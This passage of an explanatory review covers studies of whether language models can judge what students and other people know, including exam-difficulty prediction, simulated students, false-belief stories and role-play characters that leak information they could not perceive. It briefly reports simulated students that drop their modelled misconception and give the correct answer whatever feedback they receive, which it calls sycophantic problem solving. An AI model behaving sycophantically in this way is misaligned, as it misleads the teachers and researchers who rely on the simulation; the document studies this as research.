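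The estimates were also bunched toward the easy end of the scale, so the models overestimated the students. Rank correlation doesn't penalise uniform overestimation, so a model that rated every question 20 points too easy would still score 1. But when there are only three labels, bunching lowers the correlation because it leaves many questions tied. Suppose each label is correct for a third of the questions, and a model labels one question in ten "hard", always correctly, and the rest "easy". It never ranks two questions in the wrong order, but its correlation is only 0.41.

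The students' coarse labels can't be the main reason for the low scores on the SAT questions, since a perfect ranking of the questions would still have a correlation of about 0.94 with three equally common labels. The lowest average also came from the medical questions, which have a fine numerical scale.

The models' estimates agreed more closely with each other than with the students' results, particularly among the stronger models. The models therefore share some of their errors, so an exam board that checked one model's estimate against another's could easily miss a mistake.

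### Why a strong solver's own results say little

A model could try to judge a question by how easily it solves the question itself. The Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, shows why this tells a strong solver so little. It is the simplest form of item response theory, which gives every person an ability and every question a difficulty on the same scale:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

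Someone whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50 percent chance of getting it right. Take two questions with difficulties of −1 and 1:

| | Easier question (−1) | Harder question (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Student with ability 0 | 73% | 27% |
| Solver with ability 4 | 99% | 95% |

The student's chance of answering correctly is 46 percentage points lower on the harder question than on the easier one, while the solver's is only 4 points lower. If the solver tries each question once, it gets both right about 95 percent of the time, and that result doesn't show which is harder. The student gets exactly one right about 61 percent of the time, and in nearly nine out of ten of those cases it is the easier one.

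Li and colleagues fitted the Rasch model to the language models' own answers, treating them as a class of students. For 76 percent of the medical questions, at least 90 percent of the language models answered correctly. In the third that students found hardest, more than 90 percent of the language models answered correctly on 70 percent of the questions. The corresponding figure for the hardest third of SAT maths questions was 32 percent.

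Difficulties calculated from the models' mistakes had a correlation of 0.13 with the students' results on the medical questions and 0.39 on SAT maths. The mean over the four sets was 0.28, the same as for the average model's explicit estimates. Li and colleagues write that the models' own results were an even worse guide than their explicit estimates, but this is true only in comparison with the better models' estimates.

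Even when a strong model answers two questions correctly, it may give the right answer a probability of 99 percent on one and 95 percent on the other, and that difference can help show which question students find harder. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, used these probabilities with questions from the PANCE, the American licensing exam for physician assistants. How hard people found a question had a correlation of 0.39 with the probability Llama 3.1 70B gave to the correct answer, but only 0.14 with whether the model got the question right.

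The Rasch model also assumes that questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone, but the order may differ between people and language models. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) compares the average marks of Vietnamese students and language models on 18 school exams. The 2025 mathematics exam was the hardest for the students, who averaged 4.78 out of 10, but Qwen3.5-27B got full marks. That model's ranking of the exams correlated at 0.86 with GPT-5.5's, whereas none of the five closed models' rankings correlated above 0.22 with the students'. With only 18 exams, a correlation has to be nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the comparison could have missed a modest relationship of the size Li and colleagues found.

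### Is this the curse of knowledge?

Li and colleagues call the problem the curse of knowledge. The weighted average from the earnings experiments helps to show that this can explain estimates that are too high and too close together, but not a poor ranking. Suppose a model gives equal weight to the students' real chances and its own. For the two questions above, it would predict success rates of 86 and 61 percent, when the real rates are 73 and 27 percent. These estimates are inflated and bunched, much like those in the study, but they are in the right order. When a model's own results are almost the same for every question, giving them too much weight doesn't change the ranking. A poor ranking therefore means that the model had a poor idea of what students find difficult to begin with.

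Projection could still distort a model's ranking of questions by difficulty if the model rated questions as hard because it had trouble with them itself. Li and colleagues checked how well each model's difficulty estimates predicted which questions it got wrong. The average AUC was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, and the highest was GPT-5's, at 0.67. The estimates therefore showed little sign of projection on individual questions.

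The researchers go too far in concluding from the same figures that the models lack self-knowledge. They compared the models' own mistakes with estimates of how hard students would find each question. A model that predicted student difficulty perfectly would still have a low AUC if it got different questions wrong than the students did.

### Asking a model to play a weak student

If a model's ability makes it worse at judging what students find hard, one could ask it to act less able. Li and colleagues had each model answer the exam questions as a weak, average or good student. Accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. As a weak student, GPT-5 answered 93.9 percent of the medical questions correctly, compared with 94.6 percent with no role. Twelve of the 21 models did slightly better on these questions as weak students than with no role.

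Li and colleagues explain that the models' training to give correct answers overrides the role of a weak student. The instruction was also very short. For medicine, it mentioned only low proficiency in the subject, because the researchers wanted to see how the models would interpret it. To play this role, a model has to withhold answers it knows, decide which facts the student lacks, and judge which wrong option would then look attractive.

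*LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) studies the related problem of predicting which reading questions strong students answer correctly and weak students don't. It cites the term "competence paradox" for the situation where a highly capable model has to imitate people with partial knowledge.

The roles also changed the models' difficulty estimates, but not in a consistent direction. Averaging each model's estimates over the roles raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35. GPT-4.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.51 and GPT-5 from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute this to random errors cancelling out rather than to the models successfully imitating students.

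Averaging may also have helped because there are only three SAT labels. The average of "easy", "easy" and "medium" falls between two labels, so averaging can separate questions that would otherwise be tied. The gains were largest on the two SAT sets, which fits this explanation. After averaging, GPT-5 was about level with GPT-4.1 on everything except SAT maths, where it was still far behind (0.40 against 0.63). A good part of its original disadvantage therefore came from how the researchers obtained the estimates.

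On SAT maths, the best single model had a correlation of 0.56. Averaging the 14 best models raised this to 0.66, but adding weaker ones lowered it again. The Decoder presents 0.66 as the limit for agreement with human difficulty ratings in general, though in the study it applies only to SAT maths. On the medical questions, adding more models made the result worse from the start. The 0.66 is also optimistic because the researchers ranked the models by their agreement with the students' results, which an exam board wouldn't have for a new question.

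### Imitating a student's thinking

A right or wrong answer is a crude measure of whether a model can imitate a student. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) compared models with what students said while they worked. Ten students, nearly all undergraduates, had thought aloud while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. They made 630 remarks, each followed by an answer that the software marked.

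GPT-4.1 was prompted to play a novice and produce the student's next remark. One prompt contained only the previous remark, and the other added the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback. The model's remarks were much longer than the students' and followed more closely from what came before, especially with the second prompt. After a student said just "Two atoms", the model introduced and worked through a step-by-step solution. When another student said they would get the second hint, the model explained the whole solution instead.

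The researchers also converted the remarks into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and used these to compare the model's remarks with the students'. The similarity was low, at 0.16 in the first version and 0.19 in the second, where 1 is the maximum. These values are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two students' remarks would be at the same step, so the difference in length and coherence is better evidence.

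In a second task, GPT-4.1 predicted whether the student's next answer would be correct. Students got about 36 percent right, but the model put their average chance at 69 percent when it saw only the previous remark and 83 percent when it saw the rest. It also did poorly at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUCs of 0.53 and 0.57.

Surprisingly, more information about a student led to a larger overestimate. This may be because the fuller version included the problem, so the model could work out the answer and judge the step easy. The experiment can't confirm this because it added several kinds of information at once.

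The form of the question also made a large difference. When GPT-4.1 had to answer only yes or no, it predicted success 42 percent of the time with the short version and 56 percent with the long one. The 42 percent figure is close to the true rate, but the model was still bad at predicting which answers would be right. A tutor could get the average about right and still help the wrong students. Bayesian knowledge tracing avoids some of this problem by updating its estimate from each student's marked answers.

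Borchers and colleagues found the same overestimation in a second, smaller model, WizardLM-2-7B. The sample was narrow, with ten students in one subject. They also deliberately kept the prompts minimal, so the results show what a model does by default. This default behavior also matters to researchers who test chat assistants on simulated users.

### Simulated classrooms that worked better

*Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had far more success with simulated students. It used 631 multiple-choice maths questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a test the American government gives to a representative sample of students. For each question, a language model played a class of 300 students at four skill levels, from "below basic" to "advanced". The prompts described what students at each level can do. The researchers then compared the share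 of simulated students who answered correctly with the share of real students who did.

When the models were asked directly what percentage of pupils would succeed, their answers had almost no correlation with how hard pupils found the questions (−0.14 to 0.14). GPT-4o did little better. The simulated classes produced much higher correlations. Averaging the results of all ten models gave 0.72 for grade 4, 0.70 for grade 8 and 0.74 for grade 12. The three best models together reached 0.75, 0.75 and 0.82, but the researchers chose them after seeing how well each had done.

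The models that were best at maths were not the best at imitating pupils:

| Model | Maths questions it solves itself | Correlation with real pupils, grade 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 4B | 93% | 0.62 |

This is roughly what the Rasch model predicts, since a solver that sometimes fails reveals more about a question than one that almost never does. But a weaker solver is not always a better guide, as Llama 3.1 8B solves fewer questions than Qwen3 4B and was a worse guide to which ones pupils found hard.

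When Gemma 2 9B simulated a class of 50 pupils, giving them varied first names raised the grade 4 correlation from 0.61 to 0.71. The names came from several ethnic groups, and Acquaye and colleagues can't tell whether the names helped by making the answers more varied or by bringing in stereotypes about who is good at maths.

The simulated pupils also tended to choose different wrong answers from real pupils. The most popular wrong answer was the same in both groups for only 31 to 47 percent of questions, depending on the model. On a question with four options, three are wrong, so picking a wrong answer at random would give a match 33 percent of the time. The worst models did no better than that. Acquaye and colleagues call the results modestly above chance, but they put chance at 25 percent, which counts all four options. A simulated class can help an exam board sort questions by difficulty,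 but a teacher would learn little from it about what pupils have misunderstood.

Several differences could explain the contrast with the role-play in Li and colleagues' study. The classroom prompts described the skill levels in more detail, the researchers averaged hundreds of answers, the questions were school maths, and many of the models were weak enough to get those questions wrong. No single experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

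### Newer models

The strongest models in Li and colleagues' study date from 2025, and later models seem better at ranking medical questions by difficulty. Xiong and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 on 201 of the same 667 USMLE questions, and it reached a correlation of 0.44, compared with GPT-5's 0.36 on the full set. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the samples and prompts differ and a correlation from 201 questions is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction. Claude Opus 5 also reached 0.49 on 158 PANCE questions, whose difficulty scores it can't have memorised because they were not public.

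The open models show a clearer improvement. Gemma 3 27B had a correlation of 0.08 on the USMLE questions when it rated them one at a time, while the newer and only slightly larger Gemma 4 31B had 0.35. Gemma 4's correlation rose to 0.42 when it picked the harder question from pairs and a statistical model combined about 40 comparisons per question into a ranking. Pairwise comparison may work better because it doesn't require an estimate of the students' general ability. Even so, Gemma 4 picked the harder question only 64 percent of the time.

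The difficulty of the medical questions is unusually hard to judge. Their writers follow rules that forbid padding, false trails and accidental hints, which removes many of the outward signs of difficulty. In a 2024 competition, 17 teams built systems to predict how difficult these questions were, and the winner reached a correlation of 0.25. Xiong and colleagues report that a simple formula using features such as question length and exam stage reaches 0.23, compared with an average of 0.13 for the models in Li and colleagues' study.

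Results for the SAT are less encouraging. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked several generations of GPT models to label 1,443 reading and writing questions as easy, medium or hard. GPT-4.1 did better than the newer GPT-5.4, which tended to underestimate difficulty and was very poor at recognising hard questions. Some of the same researchers worked on the 2025 study, and the questions appear to be largely the same, so the new study extends the earlier result to newer models more than it provides independent confirmation.

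Whether newer models are better at this task therefore depends on the subject and the answer format. They have improved on medical questions when they can give a fine-grained score. When they have to choose between three labels, they still tend to call everything easy, which hurts their performance a lot.

### Learning from students' results and mistakes

Li and colleagues tested models without giving them examples or training them on student data, which they name as a limitation. Training helps in some cases. Wang and colleagues trained ConvBERT, a much smaller language model, on questions labelled with their real difficulty. Its agreement with the labels was 0.63, compared with 0.58 for GPT-4.1's best result, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

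In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) showed Claude Opus 5 hundreds of medical questions, along with how difficult students had found them, and had it write a guide to what makes a question hard. According to the guide, for example, a question is easy when all the clues point to one typical answer, and harder when clues mislead or several options are plausible. An easy question might describe a man with the classic signs of sleep apnea, snoring and daytime drowsiness, name the condition, and ask for a supporting finding. The student only has to remember that obesity is a common risk factor.

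Twelve models then rated the difficulty of new questions with and without the guide. With it, they used more of the scale but didn't consistently rank the questions more accurately. The guide mostly corrected the bunching of ratings, which is the part of the error that the curse of knowledge explains best.

Another approach uses a language model's ratings of questions to predict their difficulty. Xiong and colleagues describe a study by Razavi and Powers (2026), in which a language model rated 5,170 primary-school maths and reading questions on features chosen by experts, 20 of them for maths. A separate program learned from real results how those ratings relate to difficulty, and its predictions correlated with actual difficulty at up to 0.87. There is no established list of such features for medical questions.

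Unlike the methods above, *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) teaches models to make a particular student's mistakes. It trains them on worked examples of wrong procedures, much like the wrong rules in BUGGY. The models learned to reproduce ten misconceptions at once and could still solve problems correctly. So a model can imitate a weak student without losing its own ability, although a short instruction to act like one isn't enough.

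A model that reproduces a student's wrong answer may still imitate the student poorly when someone tries to correct it. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which a simulated student should switch to the correct answer only if the teacher's feedback addresses the misconception. For example, a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger gets 25 for 52 − 37. A model simulating this child should still answer 25 after being told "Check your work", because the child's rule gives the same result again, but it might change its answer after an explanation of borrowing. A model that switches to 15 whichever remark it is given has gone back to solving the problem itself.

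## Language models reasoning about people who know less than they do

To predict which exam questions students will get wrong, a model needs a general idea of what students know. In a false-belief story, like the one about the moved toy, the model only has to account for one event that somebody missed.

### Stories about a moved book

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, gave such stories to GPT-3, a leading language model at the time. In one, Sean puts a book in a box and leaves the room. While he is away, Anna moves the book to a basket. The story ends with "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the", and the reader has to supply the final word, which should be "box". In a matching version, Sean watches Anna move the book, so the final word should be "basket".

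The researchers wrote 12 stories, each in 16 versions. They mentioned both places equally often and varied which came first and last, so a model couldn't succeed by always repeating the first or last place mentioned.

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Trott and colleagues compared two of these:

log-odds = log P(box) − log P(basket)

If the model gives the box a probability of 0.6 and the basket 0.2, the log-odds of box over basket are log 3, or about 1.1. A positive value means the model gives the box the higher probability. If a model takes account of what Sean saw, its log-odds should be higher when he was away than when he was watching. GPT-3's were, and it gave the right place the higher probability in 74.5 percent of the passages, while people answered correctly 82.7 percent of the time.

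The human accuracy figure depends on which participants one counts. Of the 1,156 people who took part online, the researchers excluded 513 who couldn't say correctly where the object had been at the start and end of the story. Accuracy among all participants was only 55.8 percent. It was 73.1 percent, slightly below GPT-3's, with only the answers that named neither place removed. Trott and colleagues reasonably prefer the figure that excludes the 513 as an estimate for attentive readers, but people outperform GPT-3 only on that figure.

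Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, repeated the test with 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Only 14 gave answers that depended reliably on whether the character had seen the object move. Average accuracy was 56.4 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A version of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters scored highest, at 74.5 percent, the same as GPT-3. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The sample didn't include the strongest commercial models.

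The researchers asked how much of people's ability to reason about beliefs could come from exposure to language alone, and concluded that language could explain part of it. Some models had learned from text to respond differently depending on what a character knew, but the effect was weaker in every model than in people, even though the models were trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

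They also found that people and models both name the old location more often after "thinks" than after a phrase such as "goes to get". One possible reason is that writers often use "thinks" when somebody is mistaken. The effect in people was in the middle of the range found in models, so the statistics of language could account for it. This matters for testing because a model could get a false-belief story right by reacting to the word "thinks" without following who saw what. The versions in which Sean watches the move can detect this shortcut, because it gives the wrong answer there.

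### From what someone knows to what they will do

An assistant that correctly judges what its partner knows still has to use that judgment. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests the two steps separately with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story doesn't mention what Mary sees or believes, so the model has to infer that she can't see into the closed can. It then answers three questions: whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable.

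The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the 21 models in the current version of the study. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would give 50 percent.

| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
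| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Most models correctly answered that Mary was unaware of the mould in the can, but they often predicted that she would report it and criticised her for buying the can. Models that scored 10 or 15 percent did far worse than guessing, so they were making the same mistake consistently. People make a similar mistake when they blame someone for a decision that looks bad only in hindsight.

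The first and third columns need some caution because the main character in these stories never knows the hidden fact, so the right answer is always "no" to the first question and "yes" to the third. A model that tends to answer "no" would do very well on the first question and very badly on the third. Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8 percent on the first question, while the larger 3B version scored 62.1 percent. The smaller model's higher score looks more like a tendency to answer "no" than an understanding of what the character knows. The second question avoids this problem because it offers a choice between two actions, and GPT-5 still scored 34 points lower on it than on the first.

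Reminding models of their own answers provides better evidence that they had the right information and failed to use it. When Gu and colleagues included a model's own answer about Mary's awareness in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0 to 96.9 percent on predicting behaviour and from 24.9 to 84.1 percent on judging it. GPT-4o also improved, but still judged only 42.2 percent of the actions correctly.

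Telling the models to think step by step helped less. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a neighbour sees her with it. GPT-4o reasoned at some length that the neighbour would want to stay safe and would therefore call animal control. The neighbour doesn't know about the snake, but GPT-4o reasoned from the facts it had been given without checking which of them the neighbour knew.

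In terms of the weighted average from the earnings experiments, these models seem to give their own knowledge almost no weight when asked directly what Mary knows, but a good deal when asked what she will do. A test that asks only what Mary knows would miss this bias. The gap also varies by subject. In stories about misleading claims for health products, models predicted behaviour nearly as well as awareness, perhaps because safety training has made them careful about health.

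### False beliefs that the user states

Users sometimes state their beliefs outright, so the assistant doesn't have to infer them. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can acknowledge such beliefs when they are false, using a set of 13,000 questions called KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation). In one task, the user states a belief and asks the model whether the user holds it. The right answer is yes, whether or not the belief is true. Another task asks the same about a third person's belief.

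*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, published in 2025, covers 24 models. GPT-4o acknowledged 98.2 percent of users' true beliefs but only 64.4 percent of their false ones, and DeepSeek R1 acknowledged over 90 percent of the true beliefs but only 14.4 percent of the false ones. In the first version of the study, which covered 15 models, accuracy on false beliefs was 80.7 percent for a third person's beliefs and 54.4 percent for the user's own.

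James Zou, one of the study's leaders, gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*. Suppose he tells ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10 percent of their brains, and then asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT explains that this is a myth instead of answering "10 percent".

The explanation is correct, but it doesn't answer the question. An assistant can truthfully tell Zou "You believe it is 10 percent" without endorsing the claim about brains, and it can then correct him. Zou argues that an assistant needs to recognise what someone believes before it can fit its advice to them. For example, a patient may have stopped taking a medicine because they wrongly believe it is addictive. An assistant preparing notes for the patient's doctor has to record this belief, because it explains why the patient stopped.

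Models probably did so much worse with the user's beliefs because a false claim from the user triggers a habit of correcting people, which a story about somebody else doesn't. The comparison doesn't test this explanation, but a general inability to tell beliefs from facts can't account for the gap, because the two tasks have the same logic. If this habit is the cause, some of the "wrong" answers came from models that had understood the user, and many users would find a correction more helpful than confirmation that they believe what they just said. But the habit does harm in cases like the doctor's notes, where the belief itself is the information somebody needs.

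### Characters who repeat what they could not hear

In the tests above, a model answers questions about someone. In role-play, the model speaks as a character and usually has more information than the character does. A computer game, for instance, may record everything that happens in a scene, including who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks. The game passes this record to a language model, which writes one character's lines.

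*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) studies whether models playing a character use only what that character could know. In one scene, Alex says that a glove is in the church, and the record states that Mira can't hear him. Her companion then asks what she has found out. Qwen3.5-9B, speaking as Mira, replied that she had heard Alex mention the glove in the church.

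A character might also name the right place by luck. Zhang therefore wrote 480 scenes and gave each a twin that is identical except for the hidden fact. In the twin of this scene, Alex says that a broom is in the stairwell, and Qwen's Mira duly reported a broom in the stairwell. Zhang's measure, net use, compares how often replies mention the two facts:

net use = share naming their own scene's fact − share naming the twin's fact

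A reply counts as naming a fact if it mentions the object or the place. Net use is the percentage of replies that name their own scene's fact minus the percentage that name the twin's. If these were 80 and 5 percent, net use would be 75 percentage points. If Mira always guessed "the church", she would name her own scene's fact in the first version and the twin's in the second, so net use would be zero.

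In the first of three studies, a companion asked a character about something that had just been said nearby. The speech was either in a language the character didn't know (Chinese, Japanese or Spanish) or in English but marked as inaudible to them. Zhang tested 11 open-weight models with up to 40 billion parameters. Net use was 67 points for speech the character couldn't understand and 72 points for speech they couldn't hear, and every model scored at least 45 points on both. When Zhang replaced the speech with meaningless noise, 0.3 percent of replies named the hidden fact.

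The models also leaked information that nobody had asked for. Net use was 82 points when the companion asked what the others had said. It was still 53 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, and 50 when the companion asked what to do next.

Most of the models had read the record correctly. Zhang asked each one, outside the role-play, whether the character could hear or understand the speech. For foreign languages, ten of the 11 models were right in at least 87 percent of scenes, and in the scenes they got right, net use was 68 points, about the same as overall. The eleventh, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrongly answered that the character understood every time. Two other models, Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano, often misread the note that speech was inaudible. Misreading therefore explains some of the leaks, but far from all. In one reply, the character says it can't understand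 the speech and then reveals what it was about: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

Clearer instructions helped, though not enough for most models. When the record only listed the character's languages, the model had to work out that the character didn't understand the language in question. A sentence saying that the character didn't speak it lowered net use by 33 points, but net use was still between 39 and 69 points for six of the 11 models.

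Larger models generally leaked more in both families Zhang compared by size. When the models had only the list of languages to go on, net use rose from 14 points in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 83 in the 9-billion-parameter version. In the Gemma 4 family, it rose from 13 points in the smallest model to 70 at 12 billion parameters, but fell to 46 in the largest, at 31 billion. One reason for the overall rise may be that a very small model can't use a Spanish sentence it has trouble translating.

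A second study extended the test to actions the character couldn't see and private messages they couldn't read. In new scenes with invented characters, net use was 75 points for unheard speech, 36 for foreign speech, 61 for hidden actions and 72 for private messages. The leaks also affected what characters did. When four models chose which of two places their character would search, changing the hidden fact shifted their choices by 49 to 63 points. In a detective game, a character could therefore go straight to a hiding place that only the villain knew about.

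### When the format decides

Five of the six proprietary models in the study rarely leaked. The table shows net use in the first study, in percentage points, for these five and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model.

| Model | Character's languages listed | Speech marked as not understood | Speech marked as inaudible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
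| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 35.8 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 43.4 | 78.3 |

A model could get a low score by having its characters reveal nothing, so Zhang also tested scenes in which the character could hear and understand the speech. The proprietary models passed on the information in about 99 percent of these. They were distinguishing between what the character could and couldn't know, so the task is possible. DeepSeek-V4-Pro leaked about as much as the small models, which suggests that size alone doesn't explain the difference.

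The good results were fragile in some models. Gemma-4-31B had a net use of 51 points for unheard speech in the first study but at most 4 in the second, although the character's situation was the same. To find out why, Zhang started from the second study's prompts and swapped in features of the first, one at a time. Changing only the layout of the scene record raised Gemma's net use from 0 to 62 points. Changing only the description of the character raised Qwen3.8-27B's from 9 to 68. Both effects recurred in a second set of scenes.

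When the instructions, character description, layout and question were all swapped at once, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point. For Gemini, neither the layout nor the character description had any effect alone, so a tester who varied one thing at a time could have missed the problem. None of these changes affected what the character could hear. A developer who tests a character in one format therefore can't assume it will keep secrets after a routine change to the game's data files.

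### Is the model writing as an all-knowing author?

Zhang suggests that these leaks come from the models' training text. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe things that the characters fail to notice. A model may therefore continue a scene as an all-knowing author, even when the prompt tells it to be the character. On this reading, the model is writing from the wrong point of view rather than overestimating what the character knows.

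The third study tested this by changing the role. Some prompts had the model write the character's line as the scene's author, and others had it describe the scene as a narrator. Another version kept the role-play but added a rule that the character knows only what they could perceive and understand. The first two columns of numbers show net use in points. The last column shows how often replies passed on information the character was allowed to have.

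| Role | Foreign speech | Unheard speech | Permitted information used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 82 | 87 | 88% |
| Author of the character's line | 76 | 81 | 84% |
| Narrator | 95 | 97 | 98% |
| Character, with the added rule | 62 | 68 | 79% |

The models leaked nearly as much information when playing characters as when writing as authors, which is what one would expect if they were writing as authors all along. The leaks are still failures, because an author also has to keep what a character doesn't know out of that character's lines, as crime novelists routinely do. A narrator may tell the reader what was said in Spanish, but a character who doesn't speak Spanish shouldn't reveal it.

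Confusion about the role also can't be the whole explanation. If it were, a rule stating what the character knows should have stopped most of the leaks, but it removed less than a quarter of them. Part of that reduction probably came from characters saying less overall, since they also passed on less permitted information. It is also unclear why a different layout of the same record would make Gemma write as an author rather than as the character. A simpler possibility is that facts in the prompt tend to end up in the answer, whatever role the model is playing. Zhang examined only what the models wrote, not their internal workings, so the results are not enough to choose between these explanations.

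Extra reasoning did little for most of the open-weight models. When seven of them could think before answering, net use for foreign speech didn't change, and net use for unheard speech fell by 9 points, almost entirely because of Qwen3.8-27B. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse. In one case it wrote that two people were gossiping in a language its character didn't understand, and then had the character say where the wallet was. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved at a higher reasoning setting, with net use for foreign speech falling from 26 points to 3.

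### Hiding what the character cannot perceive

The most reliable remedy was to keep the hidden fact away from the model. Zhang used the game's record to build a "character view", which replaces each inaccessible event with whatever the character could observe. If Alex hides something while the character can't see what it is or where it goes, the view records only that Alex appears to put something away. This reduced average net use in the second study from 61 points to zero, and the rate at which characters passed on everything they were allowed to know stayed about the same. Deleting the event also stopped the leaks, but then characters usually failed to mention that Alex had put anything away.

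Models did less well when they had to do the filtering themselves. In one method, the model first listed what the character could perceive and then answered from the list. This reduced leaks in the first study by 65 percent on average. It worked almost perfectly for models that wrote accurate lists, but six of the 11 models often listed speech that the character hadn't heard. In another, the model rewrote the scene from the character's point of view, but tended to remove too much. For example, Qwen3.8-27B wrote only that Casey had said something in Japanese, even when the character understood Japanese and should have known what Casey said.

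The character view relies on a correct record of who can perceive what. This record is easy to keep for Zhang's scenes because they are short, follow templates and contain a single hidden fact. A long story with twenty characters would require keeping track of far more, and any mistake in the record would appear in the character's lines.

### From characters to live partners

An assistant talking to a real person has to estimate what that person knows, whereas Zhang's models received a statement of what the character could hear. The user also speaks for themselves, so the assistant can't make them say something they don't know. For the assistant, the equivalent error would be to leave out an explanation because it assumes the user already knows the missing fact, as the assistant did with the printer's owner. A model may make this error whether or not it leaks secrets in role-play.

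The tests show that an assistant's account of what its user knows is poor evidence of how it will behave towards that user. SimpleToM and Zhang's study both found models that correctly answered questions about what someone knew, then acted as if that person knew more. Zhang's results also matter for researchers who use language models to simulate users in tests of chat assistants. If the prompt for a simulated user includes the solution to the user's problem, the model may ask better questions than someone who didn't know the solution would.

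Hiding information is a less effective remedy for assistants, because they need the information to help. An assistant could still send a language model a separate request containing only what the user has seen, and ask what the user would conclude. This might exclude a fact in a document the user hasn't opened, but it wouldn't remove what the model learned in training, such as what a network address is or, for the models that played weak medical students, the exam answers.

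*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether improving a model's theory of mind makes it a better partner. The study used four published methods for raising models' scores on story tests. Two of the methods change the prompt, for example by telling the model to take the other person's perspective first, and the other two train the model on such stories. The researchers applied the methods to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, confirmed that story scores went up, and then had the models hold conversations on nine kinds of task.

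None of the four methods produced a statistically significant overall improvement on practical tasks such as mathematics, coding and document editing, where programs simulated the users. In one set of conversations about exam-style questions, GPT-4o reached the right answer 83.2 percent of the time without any of the methods and between 82.6 and 83.4 percent with them. Llama did slightly worse with each method than without any.

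The methods helped more with emotional support. Both prompting methods raised GPT-4o's overall score on a counselling test from 7.37 to 7.58, a small but statistically significant gain. Llama's results were mixed, and the two training methods lowered its scores for ethical conduct. Gong and colleagues also asked 100 people to talk with the models about a personal problem and rank the replies. They ranked the prompted versions slightly higher on average, but the differences weren't statistically significant for either model.

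These results support only the claim that gains on story tests don't always carry over to conversation, not that understanding a partner is useless. GPT-4o already got 93 percent of the elementary mathematics questions right, and a user who just relays an exam question gives the model little reason to consider what the user knows. Both models were also old by 2026. Real people took part only in the emotional conversations, so the study provides no evidence from live users on tasks where an assistant has to notice gaps in someone's knowledge, such as never having heard of a network address.

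## A chatbot's internal estimate of its user's education

A language model's answers to questions about a person poorly predict how it will treat them, as the stories about the mouldy crisps showed. Researchers can also look inside the model for its estimate of the user's education. As a model reads a conversation, its layers turn the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, from which it computes its reply. An impression of the user should leave some trace in the activations, even if the model never mentions it.

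A chat assistant's partner model, its model of the person writing to it, is called a user model. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for one in Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chat model whose parameters Meta has published. They tried to read four attributes of the user: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Education comes closest to describing what the user knows, though none of the four does so directly, and an assistant might fall back on it when choosing the level of an explanation.

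### Reading the activations

The researchers needed conversations in which they knew who the user was. No suitable collection existed, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write both sides of 13,900 conversations. For education, they specified one of three levels in the prompt: "some schooling" (anything before high school), high school, or college and more. They instructed the model to make sure the conversation reflected this level "directly or indirectly". In about a third of the education prompts, they added that the user might mention a diploma or degree.

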